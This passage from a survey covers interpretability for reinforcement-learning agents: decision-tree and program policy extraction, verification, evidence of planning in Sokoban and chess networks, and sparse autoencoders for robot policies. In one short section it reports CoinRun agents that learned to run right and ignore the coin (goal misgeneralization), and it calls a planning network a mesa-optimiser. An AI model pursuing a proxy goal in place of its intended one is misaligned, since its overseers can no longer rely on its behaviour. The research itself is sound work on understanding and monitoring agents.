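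Clips show what an agent does but not what it gains by doing it. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) therefore combines HIGHLIGHTS clips with the component values for the available actions. A viewer can then see, for example, that a car changed lanes and that its estimates favoured speed over safety. Both parts depend on the same Q-values, so if those are wrong, the method may choose the wrong moments and give the wrong reasons for the agent's actions.

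## Replacing a policy with a tree or a program

Researchers can replace a policy network with a policy that people can read, usually a decision tree, instead of describing the network through policy summaries or reward components. Each test in the tree compares a feature with a threshold and leads to one of two branches, and each leaf gives an action. In cart-pole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, a small tree might push the cart left whenever the pole is leaning left and turning left. Some methods train the tree to copy a network, while others train it directly on the task.

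### Why copying recorded play fails

The simplest way to copy a network is to record its play and train a tree to predict its action in each recorded state. This often works badly because the tree's own actions determine which states it reaches. A single mistake can take the tree to a state the network never visited, where it has no training examples and is likely to make more mistakes.

Suppose a copy makes its first mistake with probability 0.001 at each step and then gets every later step wrong. Over 100 steps it makes about 4.9 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if it recovered immediately each time. Ross and Bagnell, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the possible loss grows with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a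 method called DAGGER, which has a better guarantee:

```
recorded play:  cost ≤ expert's cost + T² ε
DAGGER:         cost ≤ expert's cost + u T ε + constant
```

T is the number of steps, and ε is the error rate, measured on the expert's states in the first line and on the copies' states in the second. u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert then takes over. DAGGER works as follows.

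1. Record the expert's play and train a first copy on it.
2. Let the copy play, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new copy and repeat from step 2.
5. Keep the copy that performs best.

Ross and colleagues tested DAGGER on a kart-racing game with a human expert. Copies trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were all similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAGGER, with one lap per round, the copy never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., copies trained on recorded play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. Copies trained with DAGGER also got stuck at first, but they were then trained on the actions the expert would take in those positions.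 When the expert is a trained network, getting these actions takes almost no effort.

### VIPER

DAGGER treats all mistakes alike, but a small tree can't copy every action and should avoid the mistakes that lose the most reward. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) therefore uses the network's Q-values in its method, VIPER.

1. Run the current tree and record the states it reaches. In the first round, run the network instead.
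2. Label each state with the network's action and add it to the data.
3. Resample the data, drawing each state with a probability proportional to w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a), where the minimum is over the actions.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample and repeat.
5. After the last round, keep the best tree.

A state with Q-values of 10 and 9.9, where either action is fine, has a weight of 0.1. A state with Q-values of 10 and 0 has a weight of 10, so it appears in the sample 100 times as often. If V is the highest Q-value, this weight is the same score HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips, and it has the same weakness. One disastrous action gives a state a large weight, even if the tree would never choose that action.

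| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong, with a wall as the opponent | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three rewards are the maximum possible. On Atari Pong, DAGGER needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to get a perfect score.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because they are easier to verify than networks. In toy Pong, both the tree and the ball's motion consist of linear pieces, so a standard solver can check whether the paddle ever misses. The solver only has to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, since the same argument then applies again. It found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge and the paddle moves back and forth, possibly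 missing it. The team fixed this either by adding one test at the top of the tree or by lengthening the paddle. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

The other guarantees are narrower. For cart-pole, the solver proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps under a linear approximation of the physics. For Atari Pong, the team had no equations for the game, so for each of five states they measured how far it could change before the tree chose a different action. This took less than three seconds per state. For a neural policy, a verification tool took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

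### Training the tree on the task

A tree that copies a network can waste leaves on situations that never arise when the tree is in control. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this by searching directly for the tree with the highest return. They write the problem as a set of equations whose unknowns are the tree's tests and how often the agent takes each action in each state. A solver looks for the best tree of a given size and, if it finishes, proves that no tree of that size is better.

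The method was compared with VIPER on 13 small problems, with trees limited to seven tests and eight leaves. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy of any size scores 1.

| Problem | States | VIPER | Direct search, up to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
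| Noughts and crosses | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

In the frozen lake task, the agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. The best unrestricted policy often goes through the right side of the lake, and VIPER's tree used some of its leaves to copy what that policy does there. But the tree followed a simpler route that never went that way, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left.

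Direct search did at least as well as VIPER on 11 of the 13 problems and came close to the best unrestricted policy on 8. However, it needs the probability of every transition, and the solver's running time can grow exponentially. On noughts and crosses, it still did worse than VIPER after two hours.

Most tasks are too large for this, so researchers have also adapted the gradient methods that train neural policies. This is difficult because a small change in a tree's threshold usually has no effect on its actions, and occasionally reverses one. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) presents a method called DTPO, which avoids this problem by fitting a new tree at every update. DTPO starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. After 10,000 steps of play, it calculates how each state's action probabilities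 should change and fits a tree to the adjusted probabilities. At the end, each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

The next table compares trees of at most 16 leaves with two kinds of neural policy. VIPER's trees copy the DQN agent, while DTPO is based on PPO, which adjusts the policy directly.

| Task | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | DQN network | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
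| Cart-pole, starting with the pole hanging down | 444 | 414 | 599 | 517 |
| Pendulum | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
| 3D navigation | 0 | 49 | 0 | 53 |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |

VIPER can't make up for a poor teacher policy, as the 3D navigation results show. DTPO needs no teacher, but it tends to do poorly on the tasks where PPO does. The results are averages of only three runs, and some varied widely between runs.

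Vos and Verwer varied the size of the trees and got close to the best performance with 4 leaves on cart-pole and 16 on the pendulum. The version of cart-pole that starts with the pole hanging down needed at least 64 leaves. They concede that even a tree limited to 32 leaves for that task may be too large to interpret completely, although a reader can see that it treats the left and right sides of the track alike.

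In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) make building the tree part of a neural network's task. Besides taking its normal actions, the agent can test whether, for example, its speed is above 0.5, for a small penalty in reward. It sees only the range its tests have established, not the speed itself. If the speed is above 0.5, the range narrows from 0–1 to 0.5–1. Because the network's next choice depends only on these ranges, the researchers can trace its choices through every possible set of test results and write out a tree that matches the network exactly.

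Other methods train a soft decision tree, then convert its graded tests into hard thresholds. This conversion can ruin the policy. In 2023 tests by Vos and Verwer, the converted trees did no better than random play. SYMPOL, from *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), uses hard thresholds throughout training, so it needs no conversion. According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), SYMPOL can work with any gradient-based reinforcement-learning method.

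### Programs that people can edit

In Pong, it matters whether the ball is above or below the paddle. A tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate this comparison, using many thresholds for the ball and the paddle. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) introduces INTERPRETER, a method that also allows tests on the difference between two features, so a single test is enough. INTERPRETER trains these trees with DAGGER or VIPER's weighted version of it, then turns them into short Python programs.

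Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the original networks on six of eight Atari games. They also matched the networks on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, but failed on two others, Walker2d and Hopper. Kohler and colleagues did not find VIPER's size advantage on Atari Pong, where trees with the same number of nodes performed about equally well whether or not they were trained with VIPER's weights. The researchers suggest that inaccurate Q-values or their use of a different kind of tree could explain this.

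They then edited the programs by hand. In Seaquest, a submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives no reward for picking them up, and the trained policies did not bring them to the surface. Adding one line that sends the submarine up when it has a diver raised the share of games with at least one rescue from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent.

The Pong program had a subtler fault, because one of its six tests used the opponent's vertical position, which is almost perfectly correlated with the ball's. Such a policy can fail if the opponent stops moving after returning the ball. Using the ball's position in that test instead prevented the failure and did not hurt performance in the normal game. Correcting a network this way would normally require retraining.

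### Matching the reward or matching the network

A tree used to explain a network needs to agree with it, and a high reward is weak evidence that it does. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one policy makes the best choice at all but one of its steps and earns nothing, while another makes the wrong choice at almost every step and earns nearly the maximum. They use the example to justify weighting states by how much reward a mistake would lose, but it also shows that a tree could earn a high reward and still explain the network very poorly.

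In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) argue that VIPER has this problem and propose a method that also penalises disagreement with the network. They measured win rates and agreement with the network in StarCraft II battles between equal teams.

| Copy of the network | Wins, 3 against 3 | Agreement | Wins, 8 against 8 | Agreement |
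|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGGER, tree | 77.2% | 71.7% | 22.8% | 76.7% |
| VIPER, tree | 77.8% | 66.0% | 0.7% | 76.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, tree | 87.7% | 89.3% | 24.0% | 79.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, support vector machine | 86.2% | 90.3% | 78.8% | 76.9% |

In the small battles, the DAGGER and VIPER trees won equally often, although the VIPER trees agreed less with the network. In the large battles, agreement varied little, but the win rate ranged from 0.7 to 78.8 per cent. Researchers therefore need to report both agreement and win rate. The best copy in the large battles was a support vector machine, which is generally much harder to read than a small tree.

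Two policies can agree perfectly and still choose actions for different reasons. Kohler's team used INTERPRETER to copy a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, and the program gave exactly the same amounts as the expert. They describe the rule as applying fixed amounts 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. But the program's tests also involve nitrogen, biomass and grain weight, which change during the season, so the rule and the program would probably give different advice in an unusual season.

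A proof about a tree does not carry over to the network it replaces. In toy Pong, the solver found a case where the tree missed the ball. The original network did not miss it in that case, though it may have had other faults that nobody found.

Using the tree in place of the network avoids these problems but leaves two objections. The first is that people can follow a large tree without understanding it. Anyone can trace a single decision through VIPER's 769-node Pong tree, but few could say what the whole tree does. Kohler's team raise this objection to VIPER, and it is a strong one if the goal is understanding. It matters less for verification, because a solver can check the tree even if no one understands it as a whole.

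The other objection is that a readable tree for image inputs needs features such as the ball's position, which outside a simulator usually come from an opaque neural object detector. INTERPRETER avoids the issue in Atari games by reading the positions from the console's memory. Even then, someone has to choose which features to include. If they leave out the oxygen level in Seaquest, for example, the policy can't learn to surface for air. Bastani and colleagues reply that verification needs a model of the environment in terms of such features anyway. That is fair, but the resulting proof still assumes that the detector is right.

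### Measuring how readable a policy is

A reader can follow one decision in a tree without reading every node, so the number of nodes, which many researchers use to measure readability, can overstate the effort required. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves has 1,023 tests, but each decision uses only 10. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) therefore use the time a policy takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. To make the comparison fair, they first rewrite every policy as plain Python that performs one operation after another.

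They applied these measures to about 40,000 policies, including linear formulas, trees and very small neural networks. Trees were easier to follow than neural networks by the first measure, but a compact network could score better than a tree on the second. No type of policy had the best trade-off between readability and reward in every task. A small neural network had the best trade-off in a lunar-landing task, and a tree had the best in Pong.

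Simpler policies sometimes received as much reward as complex ones, or more. In the landing task, the policy could be simplified up to a point without losing reward, and in Pong only fairly simple policies solved the game. But no policy solved Seaquest, which has 180 features. The number of features was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be.

All these policies learned by imitation, which can waste a small tree's capacity, so the real trade-off may be somewhat better than the results suggest. The measures also don't account for whether feature names are meaningful. Replacing meaningful names with arbitrary ones of the same length would make a program much harder to understand without changing its speed or size.

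### Policies with memory

A tree that takes only the current observation as input can't copy a policy that depends on the past, such as the maze agent's. DAGGER can't fix this, because its data would contain the same junction observation labeled "left" in some cases and "right" in others.

The usual remedy is to add some history to the features. VIPER's Pong tree receives the speed of the ball and the speed and acceleration of the paddle, and INTERPRETER's programs can compare an object's current position with its previous one. This works when the relevant past is recent and researchers know what to include. In the long corridor, where nine zeros follow the cue, a tree given the last four observations would still have no information about the cue when it chose an action. The number of features also grows quickly with the length of the history. The Mario copies needed 27,152 features for just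 four images and six past actions.

Alternatively, researchers could give the tree the network's hidden state. The maze agent would then need only one test, turning left if h is above zero and right otherwise. But the recurrent network would still have to compute h, so the tree would not explain how the policy remembers the cue. An extracted state machine represents the memory explicitly. A program could too, by storing the cue in a variable, but the tree methods described here do not search for such programs.

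## Finding plans and goals inside policy networks

A decision tree that copies a policy can reproduce its choices without showing how the network made them. The network may have reacted to patterns in the current observation, or it may have planned a sequence of moves and played the first. Both processes can produce the same behavior, especially in an agent that plays well. To tell them apart, researchers look for representations of future moves in the network's activations and then alter them.

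### Sokoban and the DRC network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level is lost. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets in an 8-by-8 playing area. Pushing the nearest box onto a target first may block the way for the others, so researchers often use the game to test planning.

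Most of this research concerns the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Each layer is an LSTM whose hidden state is a stack of grids, called channels, the same size as the board. The main connections link each square only to itself and its neighbours. DRC(3,3) has three such layers with 32 channels each, and it runs all three layers for three passes, called ticks, before every move. Training is model-free, with a reward of 1 for putting a box on a target, 10 for solving the level, and −0.1 for each step.

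The DRC behaves as if it plans. For example, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that making it wait six extra steps before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. But a set of learned rules of thumb might also work better with more computation, so this result does not prove that the DRC plans.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for planning. The agent must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does. The definition doesn't require a separate model of the environment, which a model-free agent lacks by design.

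### Reading a plan and changing it

Bush's team trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible labels are up, down, left, right and never. The correct label depends on the rest of the episode, so the team could label the squares only after the agent had finished playing.

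The simplest probe read the 32 cell values at one square and had only 160 weights. It did far better than a probe that read the raw board. Letting it also read the eight neighbouring squares barely improved it, so most of the information about a square's future is stored at that square.

The probes' outputs, when drawn on the board, form connected arrows from boxes to targets. In the team's examples, these arrows grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often in several places at once. Sometimes a short route appears first but turns out to be blocked, and a longer one replaces it. The team also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plan matched the agent's later moves increasingly closely.

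To test whether the plan affects behaviour, the team built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the cell state along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they used vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

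| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | Same, random vectors | Box takes long route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often worked too, and their success varied widely, so a single diverted agent is weak evidence. The probe's vectors outperformed the random ones convincingly in most of the table, and least convincingly for boxes in the first layer. The team also built the levels by hand, rotating and reflecting 25 designs to make 200 levels of each type.

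Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024, changing single steps of the plan on difficult standard levels. Editing a box's direction had the intended effect in 49.3 per cent of cases. In 82.5 per cent of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked without getting the box stuck. For edits to the agent's own direction, these figures were only 7.1 and 20.7 per cent.

The low figures for the agent and the 90 to 99 per cent that Bush's team reported come from different tests. Bush's team edited the squares along a whole route, at every step, in levels where the agent was walking to the boxes. In ordinary play the agent spends much of its time pushing, and its path then follows from the box's path. The plan for the boxes seems to matter most.

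Evaluation has the weakest support of the three conditions in Bush's study, because the evidence for it consists of examples of plans that changed after reaching an obstacle. A plan can improve without any comparison of predicted results. Researchers had to look at the network's weights to find out why the plans change.

An experiment by Du and Chung (2026) also suggests that this is the harder part of the problem. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, they gave teams of AI agents a trained DRC network and the question that Bush's team had asked, but no web access. On average, the agents recovered 8.33 of the original study's 11 main findings. They did best on the probes and failed to discover that the network plans from both ends. This isn't an independent replication, since Chung worked on both studies and the original paper may have been in the models' training data.

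### Pausing before acting

The DRC sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even when it isn't made to wait. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so training should discourage this unless it brings some benefit. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles and argued that they give the network time to finish its plan.

Most cycles began in the first five steps of a level, when a bad push can do the most harm. The decoded plans were also worse at the start of a cycle, scoring 51 out of 100 compared with 68 at the same point in other episodes. They then improved about 60 per cent faster per step than plans outside cycles.

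Two interventions support the explanation. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early cycles. When the team instead replaced each cycle with a wait of the same length, the agent followed its original route for at least the next 30 steps in 60 per cent or more of the levels, so the time a cycle took mattered more than the loop itself.

The team also trained new agents that could choose to do nothing, with a smaller penalty than for moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the agents waited instead of circling, while the total time they spent waiting and circling stayed roughly constant. A few cycles did not speed up the plan and may have been accidents.

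### The channels that hold the path

Probes combine many channels, so they can pick up some that merely correlate with the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of a DRC(3,3) network individually and found that they could interpret many of them without a probe.

| Channels | Number | What a strong value on a square indicates |
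|---|---|---|
| Box path | 20 | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent path | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The move the agent is about to make |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly the positions of targets |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No pattern the team could identify |

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50. This division matters when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, because the long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over. The second push then moves to the short-term channel.

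The team tested the labels by erasing what a group of channels had stored and letting the network recompute their values from a single observation, so the channels lost their memory but stayed active. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Because the path group is larger, the team also erased a random 37 of the path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3 per cent.

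They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take.

| What the team edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for boxes | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for the agent | 20.7% |

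The first two rows provide little evidence about planning, because those channels hold the chosen action just before the output. The box channels scored only slightly higher than the 2024 probe. Their main advantage is that they are simpler and researchers can trace the weights that connect them.

### How a path grows

Those weights are small convolution kernels, each of which carries a value from one square to another nearby. In idealised form, the kernels that extend a path do this:

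```
forwards:   right at (row, column)  →  right at (row, column + 1)
backwards:  right at (row, column)  →  right at (row, column − 1)
turning:    right at (row, column)  →  down  at (row, column + 1)
```

A box pushed right moves to the next square, so the forward kernels encode the effect of a push. Taufeeque's team describe this as part of a transition model, which the network learned without being trained to predict its environment. The straight kernels have larger weights than the turning ones, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

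The trace below applies these rules to a 3-by-3 patch of open floor, with a box (B) at the top left and a target (T) at the bottom right. Each arrow marks an active path channel.

```
1. Start            2. One extension      3. After the choice

B↓→   .    .        B↓→   →    ↓          B↓    .    .
.     .    ↓        ↓     .    ↓          ↓     .    .
.     →    T        →     →    T          →     →    T
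```

At the start, kernels that read the board mark two possible pushes from the box and the two squares from which one push would reach the target. One extension from each end completes two routes of equal length. The down and right channels then inhibit each other on the box's square. If the down channel reinforces itself slightly more, as it did in the network the team studied, its route remains and the other fades.

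In a real level with two equal routes, both were visible during the ticks before the first move, and the network settled on one before the second move. When the team removed the connections between the down and right channels, both routes stayed active.

The same kernels can undo a path. For example, a wall at the top right of the patch puts a negative value in the right channel on its square. The backward kernel carries that value to the middle square and then to the box, which cancels the upper route. Targets and boxes also contribute negative values, which keep a path from running past them.

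Taufeeque's team tested this in a 20-by-20 level where the network first follows a dead end. They changed the negative values near the wall to positive ones, and the network planned a route straight through it. They then made similar edits in cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened beside a negative value. These edits prevented the weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. Short-term channels also turn negative when two directions compete, which may explain the lower figure.

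Understanding the kernels also helped the team repair a failure. The network learned on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls, and on much larger boards its paths fade before the two ends meet. Multiplying the recurrent kernels by a constant makes the paths last longer, and it let the network solve a 40-by-40 level. The study's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but its appendix says that 1.2 solved the level and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4. Either way, only a narrow range of constants works, because stronger kernels also make it harder for the network to abandon a bad path.

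### Whether this is search, and for what

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching for one. They defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not do this. They could not find a value for each plan in the activations, and the waiting time needed for a level did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined.

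The later study did find competing paths and a mechanism that chooses between them, but it is less clear what the mechanism compares. The reward favours short routes, so a network that estimated reward should give longer routes a lower value. The team loaded the hidden state with two unfinished routes, one of length 13 and one of length 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, but it chose the shorter one when the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two.

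Which route the agent takes therefore depends on how soon and how strongly each one connects to the target. In normal play, paths start from scratch and grow at the same speed, so the shortest usually connects first. The agent takes short routes without representing their length as a penalty.

Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless compare the path values to an imperfect value function. They describe the DRC as a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Strong evidence shows that the DRC stores a route, predicts where pushes lead and discards routes that fail. Calling this the pursuit of a goal requires a broader sense of "value" than reinforcement learning uses. The DRC plans if discarding blocked routes counts as planning, but it has not been shown to compare expected returns, which a stricter definition would require.

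The explanation also does not cover how the network switches between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square can change the chosen plan. Four more networks trained from different random starting points had similar channels and kernels, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run.

All five networks, though, shared an architecture that is unusually easy to study. Its hidden state has the same layout as the board, so a researcher can see a route in it. An ordinary LSTM's hidden state is a single vector, without that layout. Bush's team did report signs of planning in a network without recurrence and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but both games take place on small grids. It is still unclear whether a general-purpose agent in a less orderly environment would learn to plan.

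### Look-ahead in chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero uses a much larger network. It normally combines this network with an explicit search, but the network also plays well on its own. It is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million weights, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied about 22,000 puzzles that this network solves but that are difficult for weaker networks.

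The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied activations from the second run into the first, one square at a time. Copying the activations for the square where the player's second move would land (the third move in the sequence, counting the opponent's reply) had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. The researchers also found an attention head that passes information from that square to the first move's destination, and a probe could predict the third move.

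*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's square mattered in most types of puzzle, while the seventh move seems close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. In puzzles with two good lines of play, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. The opponent's replies had no significant direct effect when they landed on squares that no other move used, although probes could partly decode them. A conventional chess search would depend on those replies, so the network probably uses a different method.

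Leela and the DRC were also trained differently, which affects what the result means. An explicit search picks the moves in Leela's training games, and the network learns to predict how often the search tried each move. Leela's network therefore had a planner to imitate, while the DRC learned only from rewards.

A working look-ahead mechanism does not always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations at each layer into a choice of move. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the move from an intermediate layer was correct but the final output was wrong. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner's team described were still present in these positions.

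In 87.3 per cent of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move in 97 per cent of cases. The later layers gave increasing weight to safety over attack, and when the researchers steered the network against this tendency, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. Someone who saw only the wrong moves might conclude that the network had not looked ahead.

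### Concepts and goals in other game agents

Other studies have looked for knowledge or goals rather than whole plans. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used probes to track when human chess concepts became readable in AlphaZero as it trained by playing against itself. In a 2023 follow-up, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players lack. Four grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts and then did better on similar ones. This is good evidence that the concepts can be taught, but it doesn't show how AlphaZero uses them during a game.

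A goal is easier to test for when researchers can edit its representation in the network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied an agent trained to find cheese in a maze. Eleven of the network's channels tracked the cheese's position. Editing them could redirect the agent only partly, because it pursued different goals in different situations.

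An agent can detect an object without having learned to pursue it. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied an agent trained on the platform game CoinRun. They used attribution and feature visualisation to identify what parts of its network detect, such as coins, enemies and saws. When they edited the weights to remove the network's response to a hazard, the agent failed more often because of that hazard. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Di Langosco and colleagues trained other CoinRun agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, which suggests they had learned to run right rather than to reach the coin.

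### Sparse autoencoders on policies

All these studies started with a concept the researchers had in mind. In 2026, researchers also applied sparse autoencoders, which don't require choosing a concept first, to game agents and robot policies.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer that sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules. It learned first by imitating a scripted program's moves and then by reinforcement learning. The agent often tries a move that fits one rule and switches to the other rule if the game rejects the move. Some sparse autoencoder features matched parts of this strategy. One was active when the agent opened by sending a circle to bucket 1, which is correct under only one of the rules.

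The summary scores overstate how well the features predict the agent's choices. Each feature in a group was at least 80 per cent precise for the same bucket, and at least one was active every time the agent chose that bucket. But when any feature in the group was active, the agent chose the matching bucket only 51 per cent of the time. The team also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's action scores, which encourages features that correspond to actions. They did not edit any features, so the results are correlations.

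The robot policies OpenVLA and π0.5 are a larger test. They take camera images and a written instruction and output robot arm movements. Both learned mainly by imitating demonstrations, so what their features represent may not have come from learning to maximize a reward.

Researchers disagree about how general these features are. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that an earlier study by Swann and colleagues classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA. The rest responded to a narrow set of scenes or episodes. Ahmed's team attribute this result to the earlier study's method, which averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector and relied on people to name the features. They instead trained their autoencoder on each token separately, named features by a fixed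 rule, and kept a name only if it was still at least 90 per cent precise on new episodes. Many features passed this test, including some that worked on a task the autoencoder had never seen.

They then held single features at a high value while the simulated robot moved. For 12 of 14 motion features in OpenVLA, this made the arm move in the named direction on at least 92 per cent of steps, up from at most 25 per cent. In π0.5, the arm moved along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Holding the +x feature high reduced movement along +x from 36 to 6 per cent of steps. A feature's name can therefore predict when the feature is active without correctly describing its effect on the arm.

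Ahmed's team use the features to explain failures. For example, if "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, the policy may be about to close the gripper too early. The features detected failures about as well as the full activations, but the written explanations gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. The features describe the present state or the next action, not a plan like the Sokoban network's route to a target many moves away.

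Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, asked whether OpenVLA's features predict failure early enough for someone to intervene. They estimated when a run became unrecoverable by restoring saved simulator states and letting the policy continue from them. Before that point, features separated future failures from successes with a score of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.65 for the raw activations. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the features may be no better. A strict alarm threshold caught 33 per cent of failures in time and raised a false alarm in 14 per cent of successful runs. One feature was strongly active in runs where the arm stalled near an object, but they did not test whether it caused the stall.

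Choosing a good autoencoder for such work is difficult. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from the standard benchmark for language models. Two failed badly, with scores that could fall as the autoencoder received more training. The best measure could distinguish very different designs but was less reliable for variants of one design. Chanin did not test autoencoders trained on policies, and most of these measures would not transfer easily to robot actions because they rely on text or labelled concepts.

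Researchers studying robot policies can instead replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and see whether the robot still completes its tasks. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this at several layers of the policies π0.5 and OpenVLA. π0.5 succeeded in more than 95 per cent of attempts at every layer, about as often as without the replacement. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68 per cent to between 0 and 35 per cent, even though the reconstructions captured at least 91 per cent of the variation in its activations.

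Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the policies produce actions. OpenVLA picks each part of an action from 256 fixed values, so a small error can change the choice. The arm then tends to stop moving, so the camera image stays the same and the policy keeps repeating the mistake.

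## Whether explanations help people understand an agent

An explanation can match a network closely and still not help the person reading it. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether an explanation matches the agent, whether it helps people predict what the agent will do, and whether it helps them make better decisions, such as when to rely on the agent.

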